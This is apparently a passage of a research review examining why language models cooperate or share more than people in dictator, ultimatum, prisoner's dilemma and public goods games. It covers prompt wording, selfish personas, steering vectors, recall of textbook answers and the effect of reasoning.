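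In the same study, formatting alone changed how much some models cooperated. Ye and colleagues wrote the instruction to be strategic and maximize payoff as plain prose, as a descriptive bullet list and as a table, with the same meaning each time. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullet list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Moralized wording had a smaller effect than this change of format, which did not make the prompt rude or harmful. To attribute a shift in cooperation to harsh language, researchers would need to compare it with the shifts from several neutral rewordings of the same prompt.

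Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were also highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Some of the lean toward "no" could be an effect of answer format too, rather than harm avoidance.

Avoidance of harmful acts is also too weak to ensure cooperation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in situations where the most profitable choice was unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. Models differed sharply, and they did not consistently choose the ethical option over the profitable one, although simply avoiding harmful-sounding acts should have led them to cooperate almost every time. More capable models were not generally more ethical.

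### Refusals and socially desirable answers

An open refusal is the clearest sign that a model is avoiding a choice, but researchers often remove refusals from their data. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to answer a dilemma, saying that they were AI systems without moral preferences. The researchers then asked them to pick one of the available options and analyzed that response. Ye and colleagues instead recorded a defection if a reply still contained no valid action after one retry. A model that refused to exploit its partner and named no other move would therefore have been counted as exploiting them. Recording refusals as a separate outcome would avoid both problems.

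The most direct test would be to weaken a model's tendency to refuse, leave the rest of its training as intact as possible, and repeat the games. If avoidance explains the model's generosity, it should become more selfish when the options have harsh names and change little when they have neutral ones. Cheung and colleagues' base model can't provide this test because it also lacks the rest of the chatbot training. Ye and colleagues did not alter any model's training, and Lee and colleagues leave the study of training stages to future work. None of these studies isolates the effect of refusal training on generosity.

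Models might also give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding when people do it. Unlike avoidance, this would lead a model to choose the admirable option even when it required action. The 404 Media figures count against it as a full explanation of the altruistic advice, because the models chose to help only about half the time when helping required action, although volunteering to help looks at least as admirable as continuing to help. A better test would vary whether the prompt presents the questions as an evaluation of the model's character, while keeping the options and the default the same. Socially desirable responding predicts more altruism under the evaluation framing, whereas a habit of avoiding harsh words or inconvenient actions predicts no change.

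## Difficulty in taking a self-interested standpoint

Unlike people who play a dictator game in a laboratory, a language model doesn't take home the money it keeps. According to the standpoint explanation, which starts from this difference, a model can describe what Player A would want without wanting it. Stated this broadly, the explanation covers three claims that need separate tests.

One explanation is that the model has no use for the money. It loses nothing under any division, so a convention such as an equal split can determine its choice. A prompt that gives the model a selfish goal should then be enough to make it play selfishly. A second explanation is that the model works out what would benefit the player but does not act on it. Researchers should then be able to find a representation of the player's interest in the model's internal activity, and strengthening it should change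 the choice. A third is that assistant training blocks selfish characters. The model should then play a generous character well and a selfish one badly, even when the prompt spells out how a selfish player decides, and its base version should not have this difficulty.

Giving a model a self-interested goal is often enough to make it defect, but not always. Nearly all the recent models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games defected when given such a goal, but the larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's named game cooperated despite a similar one.

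### Selfish characters

Researchers have given models selfish personas since GPT-3. In experiments that Phelps and Russell summarize, the economist John Horton told models "You only care about your own payoff" and had them choose between two divisions of money. With this persona, newer versions of GPT-3 tended to pick the more selfish division, but the persona made no difference in older versions.

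Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 more detailed characters to play. The selfish ones were a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician, and there were matching sets of altruistic, cooperative and competitive characters. They also varied incidental features of the prompt, such as the names and order of the options. They concluded that GPT-3.5 could "to some extent" make choices that fit these descriptions, more so in the one-shot dictator game than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But they also stated in every dictator game prompt that the object was to earn money for yourself, which reinforced the selfish descriptions and conflicted with the altruistic ones.

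Zhang and colleagues removed that complication by using a prompt that stated no goal and varied only one word. It described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" with 100 dollars to divide. A neutral version left out the adjective.

| Who decides | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, "generous" | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no persona | 46.4% |
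| People, on average | about 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "selfish" | 22.1% |

A one-word selfish persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's giving by more than half, so the model can take up a selfish role at least partly. This rules out, for this model, the strictest version of the standpoint explanation, in which a selfish persona changes nothing. The word "generous" raised giving by less than 3 points, so the model's default lies 90 percent of the way from the selfish persona to the generous one (24.3 of 27.0 points). The same ordering held with sums of 20, 70 or 128 dollars, and with "prosocial" and "egoistic" as the adjectives.

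Giving away 22 dollars is still odd for a decision maker described as selfish. The way Zhang and colleagues measured giving may partly explain this. They took a probability-weighted average of the valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next tokens. An average of 22.1 dollars could come from a model that usually gives about 22 dollars, or from one that puts 56 percent of its probability on giving nothing and 44 percent on giving half. The second model's probability would be split between playing the selfish character and ignoring it, which is closer to what we would expect if something blocked the model from playing selfish characters.

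The word "selfish" is also ambiguous, because a selfish person may still give something. *IDEEA (2026)*, a paper on steering models, uses two dictator-game prompts that could help test whether this ambiguity explains the giving. The weak prompt asks the model to imagine being "a self-interested person", and the strong one asks it to imagine that it prioritizes maximizing its own payoff. If giving fell to zero only with the strong prompt, the model would have needed only a more precise instruction. If giving stayed at 20 percent with both, the model would more plausibly have difficulty taking a self-interested standpoint. In two other models, self-interested personas end cooperation altogether, as described under "Recall of known answers to famous games".

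### Features that control giving

To find out what the persona changed inside Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. Many signals overlap in the list of numbers at each layer of a model. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of separate pieces:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activity, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. "Sparse" means that nearly all the f values are zero for any given text. This makes the features easier to interpret than the original numbers. For example, one feature may be active mainly in text about sadness and another in text about dividing things.

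The researchers subtracted the model's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous one, and scored each feature by how strongly the difference pointed in that feature's direction. They kept features that scored highly, and with the same sign, in nine differently worded pairs of prompts. From these they selected the top 2,048, about 0.024 percent of all the features in the model's 32 layers. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

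A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the choice, so the researchers used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the values of chosen features with their values from the selfish prompt. If giving falls, those features influence giving, because the prompt and the rest of the model stayed the same.

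They patched the features in groups, sorted by the kind of task that activates them. One group of 328 features was more active in multi-step reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics. Another group of 327 was more active in quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Patching the reasoning-task features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the quick-judgment features and 0.6 for an equally large random set of the remaining features. Patching in the opposite direction, from generous to selfish, raised giving in a similar pattern.

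Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may be tied to deliberative processing in the model, much as some psychologists think people need self-control to be generous. A simpler possibility is that the reasoning-task features could matter in the dictator game because the prompt asked for a whole number and mathematics problems also call for numbers, whether or not the model is deliberating. Two of the features they show as examples make the model more likely to write "zero" and "50". Models that reason before answering also give less, which fits poorly with the idea that deliberation favors fairness (see "What changes when models reason before choosing").

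Another result suggests that training does not block selfishness through something like guilt or refusal. The researchers labeled some features by the emotional words they promote, counting "sorry", "refuse" and "guilt" as negative. Patching these emotional features had little effect on giving, but patching features that promote words such as "zero", "keep", "split" and "equal" had a large effect. If reluctance to behave badly were holding the model back, the emotional features should have mattered more, although a word list is a crude way to identify what a feature does.

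### Steering without a persona

Zhang and colleagues then combined the 655 features from both task groups into one steering vector, a direction that leads from selfish to generous activity. At each layer they added a multiple of it to the model's activity:

h′ = h + α × (steering vector)

This time, with no persona in the prompt, a positive α moved giving toward an equal split and a negative α moved it toward zero. The vector also changed behavior in games it was not derived from. As the first player in a trust game, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with α at 1, and 2.8 percent with α at −1. Contributions to a public good also increased with α.

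Llama-3.1-8B represents the selfish choice, and researchers can steer the model toward it without mentioning selfishness in the prompt. We would expect this if the model could represent the player's interest but usually did not act on it. It is also evidence against the model being unable to take a self-interested standpoint, unless steering bypasses whatever normally prevents it from doing so.

The patching and steering results do not settle why the model gives 46.4 percent by default. The researchers found the features by comparing two characters, so the features may represent whether the character the model is playing is generous or selfish. Adding the vector to a neutral prompt could then be another way of assigning a persona. Showing that the same features produce the default would require switching them off under the neutral prompt and checking whether giving changes. Patching swaps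 their values between two personas, and steering pushes them in one direction or the other, so neither method tests what happens without them.

The vector may not represent generosity either. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as responder, but a responder who cared more about the other player would accept less. A stronger attachment to equal shares would explain the higher demand. A tendency to name larger amounts of money would also explain it, since a larger number counted as the fairer or more generous answer in all these games. Zhang and colleagues checked for that tendency with three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no effect, but each puzzle has a single correct answer that the model may have been confident about. They also applied the vector to decisions about how much of 100 dollars to save or invest. These decisions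 would be a stricter check because they affect nobody else, but the researchers treat them as a test of related preferences.

By default, Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4 percent in the dictator game but sent only 16.4 percent in the trust game, where the money does the other player more good and some of it may come back. A model that gave no weight to its own player's stake would have no reason to hold back in the trust game. It would have had to send 25 dollars even to leave both players with equal amounts, 75 dollars each, before any repayment. The difference in wording may matter, since the dictator prompt is about how to "divide" 100 dollars and the trust prompt is about how much to "send". The high figure in the dictator game may therefore reflect the custom of dividing things equally more than any general indifference to the player's money.

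### A model that is selfish by default

Not all small models share Llama's default. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that Qwen 2.5-7B with no persona gave only 15 of 100 dollars in a dictator game, less than people usually give. They call the model a "base model", which could mean either the version before assistant training or just the model they modified, so the low figure is weak evidence about which stage of training is responsible.

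Sun and Zhang derived their vector from 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, rather than by contrasting two words in a game. They averaged the model's activity at layer 20 separately for altruistic and non-altruistic answers, then took the difference. Adding three times this vector raised giving from 15 to 55 dollars. Because the dilemmas had no payoffs, this rise is better evidence of a general altruistic tendency than steering with a vector taken from the dictator game itself.

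Subtracting the vector worked much less well than adding it. Subtracting up to twice the vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made its offers rise again in the dictator and ultimatum games. The model still sounded more self-interested. With three times the vector subtracted, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer in the dictator game, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

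The model seems able to talk about the player's interest but not act on it. However, Sun and Zhang also found that strong steering in either direction made answers less coherent and sometimes produced choices that did not match the stated reasons. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction in the model, in which case subtracting altruism would not add selfishness. There was also less room to fall, from 15 dollars to zero, than to rise.

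Personas had a similarly lopsided effect. Prompts that encouraged self-interest left the model's activity and rated altruism about the same as with no prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the word "generous" changed little. Each model seems to start close to either the selfish or the generous character, so the persona that matches its starting point has little effect. A block on selfish characters cannot explain a model that starts out selfish. Zhang and colleagues note that Ma (2026) also changed prosocial choices by intervening on internal representations.

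### Greedy bargainers

A selfish persona may also fail when another player resists it. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave models greedy, fair or selfless characters in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds. The proposer proposes how to divide 10 dollars. If the responder refuses, the proposer can try again, but both get nothing if they have not agreed after the fifth round. The researchers expected a greedy proposer to ask for at least 70 percent at the start.

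In 2,700 games with six models, greedy proposers chose a strategy labeled greedy in 896 of 899 opening moves, but they ended up with only 60 to 64 percent of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suggest that cooperative fine-tuning keeps models from fully playing extreme roles. They acknowledge that they did not compare post-trained models with base models, so they cannot rule out other causes.

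Their later test of newer models shows why the final division is a poor measure of how greedy the proposer was. The table gives the proposer's share of the money in the final agreement, with the average number of rounds in brackets. Each cell covers ten games played without extra reasoning instructions.

| Greedy proposer | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
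| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% (5.0) | 50% (5.0) | 90% (1.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% (4.9) | 50% (5.0) | 85% (1.4) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% (2.9) | 83% (2.6) | 67% (3.5) |

Yadav and colleagues' own scores do not match their description of Claude Opus 4.8 as proposing an equal split to fair and greedy responders. In its opening proposals, Opus always tried to keep at least the 70 percent expected of a greedy player. The offers that fair responders rejected were on average $2.50 away from an equal share, so Opus was offering about $2.50 and trying to keep $7.50. It reached an equal split only in the fifth round, when another rejection would have left it with nothing.

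A greedy person might offer an equal split too. If the proposer expects the responder to refuse anything less than half, offering half earns 5 dollars and insisting on more earns nothing. Greedy responders also settled for 5 dollars, although the researchers expected them to hold out for 6. When the responder was selfless and accepted the first proposal, Opus kept 90 percent of the money, or 89 percent when told to reason about both players' beliefs and wishes. Its equal splits therefore give little reason to think that training prevents it from playing a greedy character.

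The six older models may have had more trouble. After adjusting for the model and the other conditions, their greedy proposers' opening demands missed the expected range by about $0.62 more than fair proposers' demands missed an equal split. No responder had refused an offer yet, so bargaining pressure cannot explain the shortfall. But it is small, and it depends on the researchers' choice of 70 percent as the least a greedy player would demand.

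### Playing villains

The claim that training prevents models from playing selfish characters has more support when the role-play is fictional. *Too Good to be Bad (2025)* tested how well models portray characters from novels and concluded that safety training makes models less convincing as villains and morally ambiguous people.

Villains have other traits besides selfishness. Kate, from *East of Eden*, had an average penalty of 3.70 for poor portrayal, among the highest in her group of characters. The study lists her as malicious, cruel, selfish, manipulative and cold. Lilith, from *City of Glass*, shares the first four traits, but her average penalty of 1.89 was among the lowest in the same group. If selfishness caused the poor portrayals, the two characters should have had similar scores. A model that writes an unconvincing murderer may also have no difficulty keeping 100 dollars for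 itself, since doing so requires neither cruelty nor writing skill. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to test models on the same characters in both a writing task and a task that involves dividing money.

### Knowing what pays, and expecting others to give

Models often fail to act on information they represent internally, even when generosity is not at issue. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-player games, a form of poker and a game about hidden identities. They trained simple classifiers (probes) on the models' internal activity to read facts the players could not see directly, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' statements about the same facts.

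The models then made poor use of this information. In about 95 percent of games, they would have earned a higher payoff by choosing the best action given what the probes found, even though the prompt for the repeated games told them that all players wanted to maximize their points. Part of the problem was that the models preferred actions named with particular letters. Sobotka and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in base versions of the models, so assistant training is unlikely to be the main cause.

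This supports the general idea that a model can represent what would benefit a player without choosing it, although a probe can also find information that the model never uses. It does not explain generosity, because errors of this kind can hurt the other player as easily as help them. Testing whether they explain prosocial choices would require checking whether they favor the other player more often than chance would predict.

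A model might also act generously because it predicts that everyone would. The standpoint explanation applies only if the model predicts that a person in Player A's position would act more selfishly than the model does in that position.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, GPT-4o overestimated how often people return cooperation by 36 percentage points, and it returned cooperation 31 points more often than it predicted people would. The overestimate could account for roughly half of the gap between GPT-4o and the human players. Difficulty in taking a self-interested standpoint could account only for the rest, which helpfulness or politeness could also explain.

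Sun and Zhang found that a model represents its own giving and its expectations of others partly separately. They rewrote their games so that Qwen predicted how much the other player would give it, and built a second vector from answers that expected others to be altruistic. Steering with this vector changed the predictions more than steering with the vector for the model's own altruism did. Researchers could therefore try to lower a model's expectations of others without steering its own altruism. If the model then gave less, this would show that its giving depends on what it expects of others.

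An easier test needs no access to the model's internals. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) published a benchmark that measures how well models predict the way people balance self-interest against the interests of others. Researchers could give a model each game in the benchmark twice, asking it once to predict what a person would do and once to decide as the player, and then check whether the model gives more than it predicts a person would.

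## Recall of known answers to famous games

According to the recall explanation, a model recognizes a famous game and repeats the answer it has read, without comparing the payoffs. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models assemble these answers from worked solutions in textbooks, exam answers and online walkthroughs.

A model can reach the known answer to a standard game by recalling it or by calculating it, so researchers cannot tell from its choice which it did. They can learn more by changing the payoffs so that the known answer is a mistake, or by using a game that few people have written about.

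### Three answers a model could recall

As with the dictator game, texts give at least three answers for each of the other famous games: the equilibrium, the answer people admire, and the average result of experiments with people.

| Game | Equilibrium | Admired answer | Average in human experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | defect | cooperate | about 37% cooperate |
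| Public goods, ten rounds | contribute nothing | contribute everything | about half at first, 15% by the end |
| Dictator game | give nothing | give half | about 28% |
| Ultimatum offer | offer as little as possible | offer half | about 40% |

Of these, only the admired answer could make a model more generous than people are.

Teo's own hypothesis is that models recall the equilibrium, or whatever else classical theory prescribes:

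human choice = classical solution + δ

model's choice in a famous game = classical solution

Here δ is the adjustment that people make because they cannot, or do not, carry out the full calculation. But the studies Teo reviews mostly contradict his hypothesis for social dilemmas. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people. Teo treats models that are fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium as all departing from human behavior in the same direction, but in the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, moving toward fairness means moving away from equilibrium. His hypothesis fits better with post-trained models' success at predicting one-shot games, which textbooks cover heavily.

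Matching pennies shows that a model can follow a known equilibrium without understanding it. One player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos stated this 50/50 answer in their prompt, so the models they tested did not need to remember it. The three larger models chose each side about half the time, but by alternating, which an opponent can easily predict. In some runs, one player won every round and the other never adjusted. In twelve unfamiliar games whose only equilibrium also requires random choice, no model came close to that equilibrium.

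### Recognizing the game

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, measured models' familiarity with an experiment by asking each model 100 times to write out the instructions. Models succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of attempts for the beauty contest, a well-known guessing game, and almost never for the 11–20 game, which is newer. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the other player's.

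Earlier studies found that models reason about other players at least as deeply as people do in the beauty contest. In the 11–20 game, most of the models Gao and colleagues tested chose 20 or 19, which takes little thought about the other player, whereas people most often choose 17. This contrast fits recall, since the models did well only in the more famous game. But some models also misread the rules of the 11–20 game. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more, and GPT-3.5 misjudged which amounts guaranteed a profit.

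In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People choose 19 more often in this variant, but the choices of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. These models had apparently not learned the original game, so they are very unlikely to have been repeating its known answer. Unchanged choices after a change in payoffs may therefore not be a sign of recall.

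Another common check is to ask a model whether it recognizes the game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules of an experiment in which players earn points by choosing the same word. They asked what the rules resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the group would end up. Most models recognized a coordination game and gave the best move, but fewer predicted that the group would end up agreeing. Only the first question tests memory, because a model can work out the best move from the payoffs it has just read.

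Models often recognize other experiments too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited 42 studies of simulated societies and found that frontier models correctly identified the underlying experiment in 47.6 percent of cases. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses disguising the dilemma as a choice between yellow and blue, with no hint of game theory. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that new labels would hide a game's structure, and think researchers need an entirely new game or control over the training data.

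### Four versions of each game

Bin Tareaf's test suite, SILICA, compares recall with calculation more systematically. It covers twelve open-weight models and 9,115 runs of five games with published human results. The games are a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a ten-round public goods game, a set of one-shot bargaining games, the 11–20 game and a naming game, in which 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs and try to settle on a shared name.

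Each game has four versions. The first is standard, the second changes the cover story and labels but keeps the payoffs, and the third changes all three. In the fourth, the result known from human experiments no longer benefits players. Examples include the altered prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which cooperating is always to a player's advantage, and a naming game that rewards players for choosing different names.

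Bin Tareaf asked twelve models, outside the game, to name the experiment, and whether they could did not predict any of the behavior measured. This counts against the simplest version of recall, in which models that know a game play it differently from models that do not. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample is small and a model might respond to a familiar pattern without being able to name it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested recall more directly by changing whether the prompt named the game. Llama-3-8B defected when the game was named and cooperated far more when the same game was unnamed.

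SILICA is the work of a single researcher and tests no model with more than 32 billion parameters. Only one model, R1-Distill, was trained for reasoning, and it completed only part of the tests. SILICA's results may not hold for the much larger models that companies offer as assistants.

### When rejecting an offer pays

In the standard ultimatum game, a purely self-interested responder accepts any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total. In SILICA's altered version, the players divide 100 points and the responder gets 40 for rejecting. A purely self-interested responder should now reject 37, accept 45, and be indifferent to 40. A responder who repeats the human pattern should accept 37, since it is above 30 percent of the total.

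The two rules differ only for offers between about 30 and 40 points. The models seldom made such offers as proposers, and seven of the nine never received one as responders. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, and presented each one twenty times.

R1-Distill rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf counts it as the only one of the twelve models to set the right threshold for the payoffs. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33, which was still too low, and Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

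The count of one may be too strict. Qwen2.5-7B raised its threshold from 33 to 40, which Bin Tareaf says fell short. But for another model, he uses "threshold" to mean the highest offer it usually rejected. If 40 means the same here, Qwen2.5-7B's threshold was also correct, because a model that rejects 40 points to receive 40 loses nothing.

He considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorized threshold. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human pattern and gives up 7 and 3 points respectively. A real dislike of unfair offers would have had a different effect. Suppose that a responder values an offer of x points at

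x − α × (50 − x),

where α measures how much the responder minds getting less than half. If rejecting pays nothing and the responder is just willing to accept 30, then α is 30 / 20 = 1.5. When rejecting pays 40, the same responder should accept only if 2.5x − 75 is at least 40, which means an offer of at least 46. Fairness of this kind raises the threshold above 40, whereas Qwen3-32B's was well below it.

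Recall doesn't fit perfectly either. The human threshold comes from the standard game, but Qwen3-32B had no threshold there. A memorized answer should appear most clearly in that game, since it is the version in the training data. The model may instead have calculated that rejecting low offers in the altered game earned more points, but set the threshold in the wrong place. The altered game alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a second version would help. If rejecting earned 20 points, a model with a memorized threshold would still reject offers up to 30, while one that calculated badly would probably lower its threshold.

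### Defecting when cooperation pays

The altered prisoner's dilemma is more directly relevant to cooperation. Cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine, but it defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Bin Tareaf could make this comparison for ten models, and three of them defected in the final round with nothing to gain from it.

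Qwen3-32B's defection in the last round is SILICA's best evidence for recall. If the model had misunderstood the payoffs, it should have defected in earlier rounds too, because the payoffs were the same throughout. A fixed ideal of cooperation would have led it to cooperate to the end. Textbooks recommend defecting in the last round of the ordinary game, and people often do so in experiments, so the model could have learned it from either. Or it may have learned something more general, such as that people act selfishly when they won't interact again, without recognizing this game.

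This behavior doesn't show in the average. Qwen3-32B cooperated about 97 percent of the time over all ten rounds, which would suggest that it simply followed the payoffs.

But Qwen3-32B seems to have recalled a selfish pattern, which cannot explain why the same model cooperated in 95 percent of rounds in the standard game. The altered game also cannot reveal whether a model has memorized "cooperate". A more useful test would keep the familiar story of two prisoners but change the payoffs so that both do better if both confess. A model that had memorized the admired answer would still stay silent, while one that chose what was best for both players would confess.

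### Human starting points

The standard games also test for recall, because a model that recalled published human results should reproduce them. The table gives the average cooperation rate, the share of the endowment contributed in the first and last rounds of the public goods game, and the share offered in the ultimatum game.

| Model | Cooperation | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
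|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 57% | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 83% | 53% | 79% | 49% |
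| Mistral-7B | 100% | 54% | 78% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 97% | 47% |
| R1-Distill | 73% | – | – | 20% |

In eight of the eleven models with enough data, first-round contributions were statistically equivalent to the human average, within a margin of 10 percentage points. No model met that standard in round ten. Contributions rose over the game in seven of the eleven, whereas human contributions fall. That decline is at least as well known as the starting level, so these models were probably not reproducing the published experiments. Half the endowment is also an obvious amount to give when asked to share, and Qwen3-14B gave half in both the first and last rounds.

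Contributions can decline in this game. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that contributes when others do, and its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent.

Punishment is a similar case. In a well-known experiment, people contributed more when they could pay to take points away from others. If models were recalling that result, the option to punish would be expected to raise their contributions too. In SILICA, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Models used the option readily, so the difference from the human result was in how the group responded to it.

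Given these results, recall of the admired answer could still explain the high cooperation rates, but the models did not apply that answer consistently. Qwen3-4B contributed everything to the public good and never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen3-8B cooperated in both games but offered only 22 percent in the ultimatum game. This inconsistency could come from recall, since a model might have learned a different answer for each game, or from differences in wording between the prompts.

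Qwen3-32B's results illustrate the problem noted earlier, that recall as an explanation can fit almost any behavior. The model nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, as an admired player would. It ended the public goods game contributing nothing, the equilibrium choice. In the 11–20 game, its choices came closer to the human distribution than any other model's.

### Option order and selfish personas

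In SILICA's naming game, the models' quick agreement depended on the order of a list of names, although it first looked like recall. Six models agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which Bin Tareaf's rule could detect agreement. In the five with complete records, the first twenty pairs all chose the first name on the list, as if they already knew the experiment's outcome. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy of a model the same names in its own random order, those five needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. The copies still settled on the same names as before, so they shared a preference for particular names, but they now had to negotiate.

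The order in which a prompt lists the actions also affects cooperation. Swapping the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85 percent to about 27 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 94 percent to about 54 percent. A memorized answer, a learned ideal or a wish to help should not depend on which action comes first. Much of these two models' apparent generosity can therefore be accounted for without any of the five explanations. Most models were less sensitive. Across SILICA's repeated games, presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons.

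Changing what the prompt tells the model mattered more often, in 56 of 111 comparisons. A self-interested persona ended cooperation completely in Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, which had cooperated in every round without it. This contradicts the strict standpoint explanation for these two models and shows that recognizing the prisoner's dilemma does not make them always give the same answer.

The persona may have led the models to compare the payoffs as a selfish player would, or it may only have led them to recall the textbook answer. Combining the same persona with the altered prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating earns more points, could distinguish these explanations. A model that compared the payoffs would cooperate, while a model that had only learned that selfish players defect would defect. SILICA does not include this combination because it changes one feature at a time.

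## What changes when models reason before choosing

A language model can answer a game prompt at once or write out its reasoning first. It predicts each word from all the text so far, including what it has just written, so a written comparison of the payoffs can change the choice that follows. Researchers can ask an ordinary model to work step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, or use a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long reasoning before each answer.

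All five explanations allow reasoning to change how much a model gives. If a model has information about what would benefit Player A but does not use it when choosing, writing it down first could help it do so. A model that avoids the word "Defect" might choose it anyway after working out that defecting earns more. A model trained to be helpful might reconsider whom it is supposed to help, and one that learned ideals of fairness from text might restate them and give more. Reasoning also gives a model more chance to recognize a famous game and recall its textbook solution, which is usually to give nothing.

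### Adding steps to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested both kinds of reasoning. They began by having GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game for four players. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. The pool was doubled and split equally, so a contributor got back 50 of their own 100 points. The prompt did not name the game or set a goal, and it labeled the choices Option A and Option B.

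GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of runs when it answered directly. With five or six reasoning steps the rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it was 33 percent. In a separate test, telling the model to reflect on its first answer, "consider the outcomes" and answer again reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent.

Additional training cannot explain these falls in cooperation, because the model was the same throughout. But both methods did more than give it time to think. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in the example Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to "ensure self-interest", a selfish goal that the prompt did not contain. The request to reflect may also have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Since nearly all the first answers were to contribute, almost any change of mind would have lowered cooperation. Repeating the test with a model that usually keeps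 its points would show whether reflection makes models more selfish or just makes them change their answers.

The step-by-step answers also had to follow a structured data format, and Ye and colleagues found that formatting alone can greatly change cooperation. But the reflection test used plain text and produced a similar fall.

### Models trained to reason

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, with 100 runs per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. For each pair, the table shows results first without built-in reasoning, then with it.

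| Model pair | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

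Only the Claude row compares a single model with its reasoning switched off and on. In the other rows, the reasoning model was also trained differently, which could have made it less generous. Claude's cooperation hardly fell in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, although it gave about 9 points less in the dictator game. So reasoning does not always have the large effect it had on GPT-4o, and some of the larger falls in the table may come from differences in training.

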